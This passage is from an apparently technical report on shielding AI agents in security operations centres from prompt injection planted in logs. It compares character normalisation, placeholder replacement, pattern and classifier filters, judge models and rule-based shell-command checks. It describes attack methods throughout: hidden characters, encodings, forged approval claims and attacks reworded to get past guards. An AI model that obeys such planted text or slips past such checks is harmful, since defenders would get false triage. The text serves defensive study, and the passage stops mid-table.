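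**Escaping** replaces the characters that mark field boundaries with codes, so that a value can't close its own field. **Labelling** then wraps the value in tags, and the system prompt defines anything inside them as data. For cloud logs, Manivannan and Alharthi also recommend that the code that groups related events read only a salted hash of each client-supplied value, a scrambled version that still shows when two values match. They also recommend that the program that lays out the final report escape the values again, because a crafted file name could otherwise change the report's structure.

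Escaping guarantees that software that parses the tags will treat the value as data. A language model doesn't parse the tags, so escaping and labelling only make it more likely to treat the value as data. Pandey and Bhujang, for example, got mixed results with labelling.

### One string through every step

The string below is a harmless search term that a website might log. Braces mark characters that a screen would hide or disguise: `{a}` is a Cyrillic а, `{0}` is a zero-width space, `{r}` reverses the display of the text after it, and `{n}` is a line break. The 30-character limit is much shorter than a real one would be.

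| Step | Text afterwards |
|---|---|
| Raw field | `Ｔhe%2520p{a}rk pic{0}nic%0Ais {r}<Tuesday> with lemonade` |
| Decode, first pass | `Ｔhe%20p{a}rk pic{0}nic{n}is {r}<Tuesday> with lemonade` |
| Decode, second pass | `Ｔhe p{a}rk pic{0}nic{n}is {r}<Tuesday> with lemonade` |
| Convert compatibility forms | `The p{a}rk pic{0}nic{n}is {r}<Tuesday> with lemonade` |
| Replace look-alike letters | `The park pic{0}nic{n}is {r}<Tuesday> with lemonade` |
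| Remove invisible and direction characters | `The park picnic{n}is <Tuesday> with lemonade` |
| Turn control characters into spaces | `The park picnic is <Tuesday> with lemonade` |
| Cut to 30 characters | `The park picnic is <Tuesday> w` |
| Escape the boundary characters | `The park picnic is &lt;Tuesday&gt; w` |
| Label the field | `<untrusted name="search">The park picnic is &lt;Tuesday&gt; w</untrusted>` |

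A third decoding pass would change nothing, so the decoder stops after the second. The lemonade survives only in the raw copy.

Shell commands have further variations in spelling, such as optional quotation marks, which only a program that follows the shell's rules can resolve.

### Idempotence and the decoding limit

A normaliser N is idempotent if N(N(x)) = N(x) for every text x, meaning that a second run changes nothing. A SOC needs this property because several of its programs may normalise the same field. Suppose a filter checks the text after one run and the model reads it after two. If the second run changes the text, the model reads a version that the filter didn't check.

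Text may still be encoded after one decoding pass. The first pass turns `%2520` into `%20`, and a second turns that into a space. Repeating the decoder until the text stops changing solves this case, but a later step can produce new encoded text. For instance, NFKC converts a full-width percent sign into an ordinary one, which may complete a code that the decoder has already passed over. It is safer to repeat the whole sequence, from decoding to the removal of control characters, until a full round leaves the text unchanged.

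Escaping has to stay outside that loop. A second round of escaping would turn `&lt;` into `&amp;lt;`, and a decoder that handles HTML entities would turn `&lt;` back into `<`. The program should therefore escape and label each field once, when it assembles the prompt.

Repeated decoding also needs a limit. Percent decoding always shortens the text, so it must end, but compressed data can expand to thousands of times its size. A normaliser that tries every encoding on every field will also destroy some ordinary words. For example, `password` is valid Base64 and decodes to meaningless bytes. It makes more sense to decode only the encodings a field normally contains, with a cap on the number of layers and the size of the result. A filter can try other encodings on a copy of the text.

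If the text is still changing when the decoder reaches its cap, it isn't in standard form and idempotence isn't guaranteed. The pipeline should withhold that field from the model or send it to a person.

### What character cleaning gained in tests

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (September 2026) show what a scanner misses when it has no decoder. They studied AP2, a protocol that lets software agents shop and pay on people's behalf. Their defence includes a scanner that looks for planted instructions in merchants' product descriptions, and they list the disguises it can detect.

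| How the instruction was written | Detected | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | Yes | |
| Zero-width characters | Yes | |
| Web-page character codes | Yes | |
| Wide letters | Yes | |
| Six languages other than English | Yes | |
| Inside a code block or a web-page comment | Yes | |
| Base64 | No | Decoding Base64 first |
| Percent codes | No | Decoding percent codes first |
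| An identifier split across several fields | Partly | Joining the pieces first |

Louck and colleagues did not test layered encodings, such as compressed data written in Base64. They say catching these would require decoding until the text stops changing and scanning it at every level. The list gives no success rates, so a "yes" for a technique may not hold for every instruction that uses it. The two missing decoders would be easy to add. Split text is harder to handle because each piece can already be in standard form, and only the combination is suspicious. A SOC would have to decide which fields, or even which log entries, to join before scanning.

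The benchmark *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, January 2026) measured how much normalisation changes what models do. Guo and Wei planted instructions in 6,200 pages resembling social media posts, then had open models answer questions using pages retrieved by a search. The models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, were small or old even then. Normalisation applied NFKC and removed control and zero-width characters. Sanitisation, a separate defence, removed hidden parts of the web page. The full set of defences also required the model to cite the retrieved text for every sentence of its answer. The table shows how often the models followed the planted instruction.

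| Where the instruction was hidden | No cleaning | Normalised | Sanitised | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 33.1% | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 29.3% | 9.8% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 27.0% | 11.1% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.4% | 9.3% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 7.8% | 23.0% | 4.2% |
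| Average | 24.9% | 21.3% | 13.1% | 4.7% |

Normalisation cut the success of zero-width attacks by two thirds and had almost no effect on the others. About 85% of the fall in the average comes from zero-width attacks, so the size of that fall depends mostly on how many of them a test includes. Sanitisation would do little for log fields, which have no hidden page elements, but it could help with web pages and emails that a SOC collects as evidence.

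The results were similar on 2,350 real blogs, documents and forum pages. Of the attacks adapted to the defences, 28.9% succeeded without cleaning and 22.2% after normalisation. The benefit is modest, but normalisation added only about 5 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second.

Guo and Wei also categorised the attacks that got past their defences. In 49% of them, the instruction was in the visible body of the page, so there was nothing to clean. Another 31% used invisible or look-alike characters that were preserved by the formatting of code blocks. Code is hard to normalise because changing a character can change what a program does. A SOC that examines scripts would do better to leave the code intact and mark the unusual characters.

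### Replacing whole fields

Cleaning changes how a sentence is written, but the model still reads it. A stricter approach replaces the attacker's words with a typed placeholder, such as `User#12` for a user name. The placeholder shows that a user name was there and lets the model follow it from one entry to the next without reading the original text.

Pasquini and colleagues built a defence of this kind, AIOpsShield, to counter their own false-remedy attack on agents that diagnose faults. They first posted the work in August 2025, and the paper is for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. They tried the attack on 36 combinations of application, agent design, model and remedy, and it succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% against the newer GPT-4.1. Another model judged whether each proposed fix matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no errors in its judgements of the 20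 runs they checked by hand. The attack also worked without an alert, succeeding in 11 of 15 runs in which the agent inspected the system on a schedule.

AIOpsShield starts by finding the fields an outsider can fill. Before the agent goes into service, a crawler lists the places where the application accepts input, and a second program sends a unique marker word to each. An attacker's text could appear anywhere the marker does in the logs, measurements or request records.

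A language model then writes a template for each affected type of entry. For loosely structured logs, the template is a regular expression, a pattern that describes which parts of a line are fixed and which vary. The model receives five copies of the entry with random characters in place of the marker, so that the pattern doesn't depend on the marker's shape. Ordinary software tests the pattern and returns any failures to the model for another attempt. This stage uses no text from visitors, so an attacker can't use the logs to influence the templates.

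Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield checks everything the agent retrieves against the templates. If a line contains a long, persuasive sentence as the username, followed by "is not registered", AIOpsShield replaces the sentence with a placeholder, and the agent reads only that `User#12` is not registered. The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see, for example, that one username failed fifty times from three addresses.

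The set-up produced 84, 12 and 132 templates for the three test applications. The researchers then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded.

That result shows that replacement works on fields the defender has found. It is weaker evidence that the defender will find them all, because AIOpsShield located the fields with the same crawler and input generator that the attack used to plant its text, so the attack had little chance of reaching a field that the defence had missed. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage here, since they know the application's source code and can add entry points by hand. This is a fair argument for a company protecting its own application, but a SOC collects logs from dozens of other companies' products and often has neither their source code nor a safe way to send marker words through them.

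The researchers also can't guarantee that a generated pattern is correct for every input, so they advise having a person check it. They add that some logs may have no structure that a pattern can capture, and that AIOpsShield protects only this route into the agent, so it would not stop an attacker who had installed a malicious tool.

Replacement could also make the agent worse at its job. In a test without attacks, a GPT-4.1 agent tried 12 tasks three times each. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. But it never succeeded on five of the tasks in either condition, so those tasks couldn't reveal any harm. The faults in the tasks were a misconfigured network port and an unregistered database user, which an engineer can diagnose without reading anything a visitor typed. The test is therefore weak evidence about security investigations, which often depend on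 that text. The paper suggests that its attacks would transfer readily to AI systems in a SOC, but leaves that setting to future research.

*AOHP* (2026), an open-source system for running personal agents, suggests one way to recover some of the lost information. To protect privacy, it replaces payment card details and home addresses with typed placeholders and keeps the originals in a vault. The agent can ask a trusted program to compare or check the hidden values, and it receives only the result. A SOC could do the same with attacker-controlled fields. The agent might ask whether `User#12` is on the list of former employees, or whether a hidden web address matches a known attack pattern, and get a yes or no. The attacker would still influence the answer but could no longer insert text into it. Nobody has published a test of this arrangement against injection in a SOC, and it works only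 for questions someone has thought of in advance.

Programs could also avoid free text at the source. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes that they write typed records of what changed instead of log sentences, which would save the work of deriving templates afterwards. Placeholders would still be needed, because a typed record of a failed login has to store the username as text if anyone is to read it.

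### A false claim in standard form

Like escaping, the other cleaning steps leave *the picnic has moved to Tuesday* unchanged. The sentence is already in standard form, so N(x) = x whether or not it is true. A forged note saying that the security team has approved a scan also passes through unchanged if it is in standard form. Normalisation can standardise the characters in a field, but it doesn't check whether the text is true.

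Louck and colleagues tested whether a factual claim in a merchant's text can steer a shopping agent without an instruction. The text either told the agent to promote a more expensive product or stated that this product was the in-stock successor to the cheaper one. Recent Claude Opus models followed the instruction in about 3% to 4% of 90 scenarios. When the text made only the factual claim, 27 models from six organisations acted on it 72% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios and acted on the claim in 9 of 32. The instruction and claim scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough.

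The same tests show that models can resist such claims. Claude Opus 5 acted on none of the 32, and in related tests it sometimes offered to check availability with the merchant. Checking is also the right response in a SOC, provided the answer comes from a source the attacker can't write to. A survey, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), recommends comparing each claim with independent measurements. If a full disk is logged as the cause of a fault, the agent can look up the disk's free space, and it can check a claim of approval against the list of approved scans. The survey also notes that Pasquini and colleagues test manipulated logs directly, while much of the other evidence comes from general-purpose agents.

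Text is still worth cleaning first, because one invisible character can hide a known phrase from a filter that would otherwise catch it. But the gain depends on what the filter can recognise. When Louck and colleagues had two models repeatedly reword planted instructions to get past a scanner, 79% of those meant to alter the shopping cart succeeded. The reworded instructions could all be in standard form already, in which case normalisation would not change them.

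### Keeping the evidence

Investigators have good reason to object to this rewriting, because it can remove evidence. Unusual characters are often the best clue in a data field. A domain with one Cyrillic letter is evidence of phishing, and an invisible character in a username suggests that someone tried to get past a filter. Analysts also search other machines for the exact string an intruder used, and a cleaned copy may no longer match it. Replacing text with placeholders removes even more evidence, because it hides the words as well as their spelling.

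The usual approach is to normalise a copy of the text. AIOpsShield changes only what the agent retrieves and leaves the stored logs complete for human operators. Metere's design instead removes control characters before storing the log entry. That is reasonable for an assistant's record of its own activity, but a store of evidence should keep the original bytes.

Manivannan and Alharthi go further and argue that a crafted string should appear word for word in the final report, because suppressing evidence is itself a failure. They propose testing three things separately: whether the string appears in the report, whether the model acts on it, and whether it triggers an unintended tool call. A system that passed only the last two tests might be safe but would not show the analyst the original string.

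This can be combined with placeholders. The model can draft its report using `User#12`, and ordinary software can then restore the original text, escaped and marked as the visitor's own words. The restored version should go only to people. If another agent reads the report, it needs the version with placeholders, or the attacker's text will reach a model.

Keeping both the original and normalised copies also lets the pipeline count the changes between them without using a model. A field that needed three rounds of decoding and lost forty invisible characters deserves attention regardless of its content. The count has to allow for the type of field and the languages in use, since emoji and Persian names can legitimately contain invisible characters and would otherwise raise constant false alarms. It would also miss a false claim written in plain text, because normalisation leaves that text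 unchanged.

The comparison will be useful months later only if the pipeline records what it changed. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose making a record each time text moves within an agent system. The record would hold the text's source, a trust label, fingerprints of the versions before and after, the checks that ran, and a pointer to the full original in a protected store. It would also include a fingerprint of the previous record, so that later alterations could be detected. In their tests, writing and checking these records took microseconds when no check needed a model.

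Shah and Kathrotia warn against using a log entry's text to identify its source, because an attacker can add a line falsely attributing the entry to the company's own scanner. In an earlier study they cite, a single planted line of this kind defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The source label has to come from the code that fetched the entry, because that code determines where the entry is read from.

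## Filters that decide what reaches the model

A forged note saying that the security team approved a scan reads the same after cleaning. To keep it from the model, a pipeline needs an input gate, a check that passes each piece of text, stops it or sends it to a person. Most input gates match patterns, run a trained classifier or ask a second language model.

### Pattern matching

A pattern filter compares each field with its author's list of words, phrases and regular expressions typical of injections, and returns any matches. The keyword scrubber that Pandey and Bhujang tested was a pattern filter. A check takes less than a millisecond and needs no model, so a SOC can run it on every line it collects. An analyst can also see which pattern a line matched.

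Attackers can evade pattern rules by rewording their commands. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the pattern rules of an open-source tool, prompt-shield, on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks. The rules caught 64%, 55% and 85% of the attacks in the three benchmarks. They caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to drop its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect attacks that lacked the usual words. Munirathinam wrote the tool but did not use these benchmarks to design its rules.

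Other rule sets have done much worse. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that combines rules with a language model. The rules alone caught between 3% and 48% of attacks, depending on the benchmark, and raised no false alarms on the harmless texts.

### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, developers train a small model on thousands of texts labelled harmless or hostile. The model splits a new text into tokens, condenses them into a list of numbers, and turns that list into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability of an attack. The gate stops any text that scores above a threshold, often 0.5. A classifier can recognise some attacks that no rule describes and is small enough to run on a company's own machines, but its scores come with no explanation.

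*Confidently Wrong*, a June 2026 study of injection detectors in general, examines what happens when a classifier gives a real attack a very low score. The next program may take that score as strong evidence of safety, which makes the miss worse than having no classifier. A SOC has another reason to be careful with low scores, because an injection score doesn't measure whether the logged request was, for example, an attempt to break into a database.

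Many classifiers can read only 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time, so software splits longer texts into windows and often flags the whole text if any window scores too high. If each window independently has a probability p of a false alarm, a harmless text with N windows will be flagged with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. With a 1% false-positive rate per window, such a document has a 98% chance of being wrongly flagged. Under the same assumption, if a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of log entries and a SOC discards any batch with a flagged entry, it will discard about 18% of harmless 200-entry batches.

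### What newer classifiers changed

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 classifiers released between 2023 and 2026 on text that agents receive from their tools. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo (office work, travel and banking) and τ-bench (customer service), without a model or an attacker, so every result was known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the same calls and labelled any result that had changed as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code.

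The false-alarm columns below use each classifier's default threshold. The other columns show the share of attacks caught after Liu reset the threshold to allow 1% false alarms.

| Classifier | Year | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 2024 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 2025 | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
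| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2025 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 2026 | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 2026 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 2026 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The best newer classifiers raise very few false alarms on tool results. Horizon-Labs would have stopped none of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, while PIGuard would have stopped about 60% of them at its default threshold. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." a score of 1.00.

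Catch rates carried over poorly from one benchmark to another. Liu attributes this to the form of the training texts. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which helps explain its 95% catch rate on that benchmark. The data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short separate prompts. When those attacks appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught them no more often than attacks absent from its training data. Shah found a similar gap with logs: guards missed text planted in a log but caught the same text when it was presented alone.

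None of the three benchmarks contains security logs, so a SOC can't use this table to choose a classifier and would have to compare them by planting test sentences in its own logs. Liu's figures are also somewhat too favourable, because the attacks were fixed and Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts used for scoring.

Another new design examines the protected model's internal computation as it reads the prompt, before it answers. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) scores such detectors separately on attacks that succeed and attacks that fail, to test whether they detect planted text or a model that is about to obey it. The difference matters in a SOC, where logs are full of hostile text that the model should read but not obey. But these detectors need access to the model's internals, which companies that use a model through an API don't normally have.

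### Asking a second model

The third option is to give the text to another language model, often called a judge. Software puts the text in a prompt with a question, such as whether it contains an instruction to the reader, and the judge returns yes, no or a probability. A judge can follow a new policy without retraining and, unlike most classifiers, can take into account what the user asked for.

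Checking inputs with a language model is by far the most expensive gate. In one comparison by Liang and colleagues, checks that used a language model took between about two and eight seconds each. Their full system averaged about five seconds and a tenth of a US cent per input. At that rate, checking a million log lines one after another would take about 60 days and cost about $1,000. Running the checks in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost.

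OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two ways the company limits compute and delay for a similar internal model. Small classifiers choose which content the model should assess, and in some cases the model runs in the background while the user carries on. Background checking would suit a SOC that only wants summaries, since an analyst can correct a summary later. It is a poor fit for an agent that may have changed the firewall before the check finishes.

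Language-model judges don't always catch enough attacks to justify the compute they use. Liu tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, as judges at a 1% false-alarm rate. They caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best classifiers, and at most 15% on BIPIA. Liang and colleagues' judges caught every attack on AgentDojo without a false alarm, but only half of the attacks on a harder benchmark.

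The wording of the question matters too. Liu asked whether the text tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested, and found that this question covered some kinds of attack but missed others. A forged approval might well get past both this question and the simpler one about instructions, because it only makes a false claim.

### Records of attacks and orders to the reader

Security logs are hard for all these filters because they legitimately describe attacks. For example, an alert written for an analyst might report that a visitor tried to make the company's chatbot ignore its rules. The alert contains the words that a pattern filter looks for and resembles the attacks that a classifier was trained on. If it quotes the visitor, a judge will also find a real instruction in it. The filter has to distinguish text that reports an instruction from text that gives one to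 the model reading it, but a quoted instruction can do both.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested their pattern filter on 1,472 harmless prompts, mostly about security, prompt design and the behaviour of AI models. The filter wrongly flagged 23% of them. On ordinary test data it had caught only 3.5% of attacks and raised no false alarms, so security-related words probably triggered the false alarms on the harmless prompts.

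The best classifier Shire and Kim trained had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data, where it wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. It flagged 31% of the security-related prompts taken from public collections and 48% of those written to be difficult. Shire and Kim then changed the format of some prompts, such as by wrapping them in JSON, a common format for logs and tool results. Across three such changes, the false-positive rate was 81%.

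Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because in one training run the classifier gave 32% of the 1,472 harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three trained detectors, and no detector reached an F1 of at least 0.95 with a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the public prompts. Extra training on difficult harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples but left many on the public prompts. A SOC might do better by training on its own harmless logs, but Shire and Kim did not test training data matched to the texts a filter would receive.

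The larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost none of Liu's harmless banking and shopping results, but 15% of Shire and Kim's prompts. Those were chat prompts chosen to cause mistakes, so the rates can't be used to predict false alarms in a SOC. They do give reason to doubt that the low false-alarm rates in Liu's table would hold there.

A SOC also has to decide what to do with a flagged entry. If the filter deletes it, intruders could hide their activity by making it look like an injection. It would be safer to withhold only the free text from the model, keep the time, address and event type, and show the original entry to an analyst.

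### Checking the text that the model will read

A good filter can still fail if it checks the wrong copy of the text. Crawford and McClure showed this at the US Naval Postgraduate School in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* (May 2026). They built 20 programs containing text that imitated the structure of an agent's conversation, to make the agent describe a different program. A pattern filter looked for the usual formatting of such text. When they changed the formatting, the filter caught none of the 20 files, but eight of the attacks still worked on Qwen3-8B and ten on a larger model.

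They also trained a classifier on samples from 140 small programs. It caught all 20 files in both formats from their lists of strings. It did worse on the decompiler's reconstructed code, where it flagged 15 of 24 functions containing planted text in the original format and 17 of 24 after the change.

A file's strings and its reconstructed code don't always contain the same text, so a filter that checks only the strings can approve a file even if the agent later reads planted text in the code. To avoid this, the filter must read exactly what the model will read, including the output of every tool, with the same normalisation and truncation. CAITLYN, for example, scans only the beginning and end of inputs larger than 1 MiB, so the middle goes unchecked if the agent receives the whole text.

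### Attackers who know the filter

The tests described so far mostly use attacks that were not written to defeat a particular filter. In April 2025, Hackett, Birch and colleagues reported in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* that altering characters or wording could get attacks past six prominent guards, in some cases every time. Later that year, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported success rates above 90% against three of four guards when the attacking program could see each guard's score and keep revising its text.

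An outsider attacking a SOC doesn't see the scores, so those conditions are harsher than most real ones. But several of the guards are open models that anyone can download and test attacks on, so a SOC that uses one unchanged shouldn't rely on secrecy.

Combining different filters may help. Munirathinam adapted 20 attacks to evade a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style, and its detection rate fell from 100% to zero. The full set of detectors still caught all 20. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the attacks targeted only one detector and a determined attacker would target the whole set.

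*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that worked was ordinary code that checked each answer before delivery, which allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such code can work well when its developers know what the secret looks like, but it has no comparable way to recognise a false summary of an intrusion.

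### A guard that is open to injection

A judge is a language model that reads the attacker's text, so it is open to the same attack as the model it protects. Planted text that can cause a triage model to write "benign" may also cause a judge to write "safe".

In October 2025, OpenAI published results from tests of how easily users could hijack gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models it had trained to label text according to a written policy. In one test, the system prompt told the model not to say a phrase unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make it say the phrase anyway. The larger guard scored 0.728 and the smaller one 0.512 (higher is better), while the general-purpose models they were built from scored 0.780 and 0.639. Training these models as guards had not made them harder to hijack in this test, although the larger guard was better than its original at keeping its system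 prompt secret. The test used chat, which OpenAI does not recommend for these models, so it doesn't measure how often planted text would change a label.

More direct tests gave conflicting results. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) includes an example in which DataSentinel, a detector built on a language model, failed every time against an attack adapted to it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) tested a language model that removes planted instructions from text. The researchers wrote attacks addressed to the filter itself, and fewer than 1% succeeded. However, they picked one of these attack texts at random for each benchmark sample, whereas a real attacker would keep using whichever worked best.

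A judge model that makes mistakes can still be useful. It has no tools, so planted text that misleads it can only cause a wrong verdict, and that text must still mislead the main model. The benefit is probably smaller if both models come from the same family, since the same wording may mislead both.

The order of the checks also determines how much protection a judge adds. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested a gate for robots that first checked every message against rules and sent certain suspicious ones to a judge. Disguised attacks got through in 58 of 570 trials. In all 58, the rules had passed the message as clean, so it never reached the judge. The gate's protection was therefore limited by its list of patterns, and the trials provide little evidence about whether planted text could have fooled the judge.

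CAITLYN's rules can block a message, but anything they don't block goes to the language model. This removes the weakness in Dorzhiev's gate, but it would take far more computation, because nearly all log lines are harmless and the model would have to check them all.

### When the guard gives no answer

A guard can crash, time out or return output the pipeline can't read. When that happens, a gate that fails open lets the text through unchecked, while one that fails closed keeps it out until the guard recovers. CAITLYN's connections to agents fail open by default so that agents remain responsive, whereas Dorzhiev's judge blocks the message after any error.

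Failing open is risky when an attacker can cause the failure, for instance by sending enough traffic to overload a slow judge. Failing closed is also risky in a SOC, because the same traffic could leave the triage model with no input during an attack.

Whether a filter should fail open or fail closed depends on what the model can do. An agent that can change the firewall should fail closed, since one unchecked entry could lead to a harmful action. A model that only writes summaries may reasonably fail open if the summary clearly states that the filter was down. In both cases, the entries should remain in the SIEM, where its own rules and the analysts can still use them.

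### A million log lines

Suppose a SOC screens a million log lines, ten of which contain planted instructions. Its filter has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent by the standards of the studies above. The filter catches nine or ten of the attacks but also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless lines, so only about one flag in 106 is correct.

Better recall would hardly change this, because a perfect filter would catch at most one more attack. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one harmless line in 100,000, to bring false alarms down to one for each correct flag.

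A detector that scores well on a common measure can still raise mostly false alerts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors that monitor an agent's behaviour for signs of an attack. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would score a random attacked run above a random unattacked one about 88% of the time. When 2% of runs were attacks, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. Results also depended on which harmless runs the test included, because several detectors flagged the difficult ones more often.

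Published tests are too small to show that a filter is good enough. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model raised no false alarms on Liu's 1,533 harmless τ-bench results. By a standard statistical rule, its true false-alarm rate on such text could still be as high as 0.2%, or 2,000 per million lines. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.001%, a SOC would need to run the filter on about 300,000 harmless lines without a false alarm. A SOC has plenty of logs for such a test, and staff would only need to check the lines the filter flagged.

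A SOC can also reduce false alarms by screening only the text about to enter a prompt. If its agents read 5,000 entries a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces five false alarms a day. But agents tend to fetch the entries behind an alert, which are more likely than most to describe attacks. At the 31% rate that Shire and Kim found for security-related prompts, the same 5,000 entries would produce more than 1,500 false alarms.

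## Checking shell commands with fixed rules before asking a model

Some planted text will get past any filter, so it also makes sense to check each shell command an agent issues before it runs. A second model can do this, but it has to read the command, and an attacker may have chosen some of the words. An attacker could, for example, use the file name or the comment in `touch "the picnic has moved.txt" # bring a blanket` to pass a message to the second model.

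Judge models often receive the command exactly as the agent wrote it. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a checker for agents' actions that includes the action's raw text and a description of it in the judge's prompt.

Fixed rules, such as one that checks for writes to a system folder, give the same result whatever comments an attacker adds to a command. If rules can settle most commands, the model only has to read the rest, so an attacker has fewer chances to mislead it. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a checker that works this way.

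### Putting a command into standard form

CARE starts with canonicalisation, which is normalisation for shell commands. Unicode cleaning isn't enough because the shell has its own quotation marks, escapes and ways of wrapping one command inside another. For example, `sh -c "ls 'reports'"` starts a second shell just to list a folder, and a canonicaliser can reduce it to `ls reports`. CARE also undoes a limited amount of encoding. It never runs any part of the command, and it keeps the original words beside the rewritten ones so that later checks can search both.

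A parser then turns the command into a syntax tree, a diagram of its grammar that shows which words are programs, which are options or files, and which programs pass their output to others. A plain text search for `rsync` would flag a file called `notes on rsync.txt`, but the tree shows that `rsync` is part of a filename and won't run.

Parsers fail on some commands. If CARE's parser fails and the command's text contains a high-risk term, CARE denies the command. In a test of 65 dangerous bash commands, the parser failed on 11% and CARE detected 89%. Liu and colleagues describe the parsing failures as denials, but the two figures add up to 100%, which suggests the test counted those commands as missed.

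Fixed checks are most reliable when the question has an exact answer. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a checker for invalid commands on 9,930 shell commands. The checks for correct syntax and for an existing program caught half of all the errors with no false positives. A third check, for whether the program accepts a given option, relied on incomplete help texts and caused all the false positives. Judging whether a command is dangerous is harder, since most dangerous commands are valid.

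### Four scores and two thresholds

CARE scores each command c from 0 to 1 in four ways:

- **Meaning:** s_meaning(c) = min(1, β + Σ bⱼ). The base value β depends on the type of program. It is 0 for programs that only read, 0.15 for local file changes, 0.40 for network transfers, 0.75 for changes to permissions and 1.00 for destructive commands. Each bⱼ adds something for a risky option or target.
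- **Paths:** s_path(c) = max γ(access, sensitivity), taken over every file the command names. Reading an ordinary system file scores 0.10, writing to it scores 0.70, and any access to stored credentials scores at least 0.85.
- **Patterns:** s_pattern(c) = max (π × confidence), taken over every rule that matches. CARE has 139 rules. The weight π is 1.00 for the 92 based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It is 0.85 for the 31 based on GTFOBins, a catalogue of ordinary programs that attackers misuse, and 0.60 for 16 that Liu and colleagues wrote themselves.
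- **Structure:** δ(c) = max αᵢ, taken over the risky structures in the syntax tree. Feeding text to a program that will run it as code scores 1.00, while an ordinary link between two programs scores 0.05.

A weighted sum combines them:

score(c) = 0.3 × s_meaning + 0.3 × s_path + 0.3 × s_pattern + 0.1 × δ

CARE allows commands that score below 0.15, denies those that score 0.35 or more, and issues a warning for anything in between. Liu and colleagues chose these thresholds using 1,313 commands that they kept out of the main test. They describe the score as an auditable rule of thumb rather than a probability of harm.

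One of their examples, `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/`, is a harmless command that copies finished software to another machine. It is already in standard form, so canonicalisation does not change it.

| Score | Reason | Value | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Network transfer | 0.40 | 0.120 |
| Paths | No sensitive location | 0 | 0 |
| Patterns | Matches a rule for copying between machines | 0.75 | 0.225 |
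| Structure | Nothing risky | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.345 |

The total is just under the denial threshold, so CARE issues a warning. It then checks whether the rules already provide enough evidence to deny the command without a model. Any of three conditions would do:

- a rule from one of the two public catalogues matches with a weighted confidence of at least 0.80;
- the command writes to a protected system location or touches stored credentials;
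- the meaning score is at least 0.70 and the program belongs to a high-risk class.

The `rsync` command meets none of these conditions, so it goes to the judge, which allows it. Without the conditions, a destructive command that triggered only one of the four scores would always go to the model, because no single score can contribute more than 0.30 to the total.

### What the rules caught

The main test used 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 harmless. Most of the dangerous ones came from Atomic Red Team, a public library of simulated attacks, and most of the harmless ones came from a collection of everyday commands. Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model running on the researchers' own server, was the judge both within CARE and as a separate guard. The table converts the published rates into counts.

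| Guard | Dangerous commands caught (of 220) | Harmless commands blocked (of 329) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
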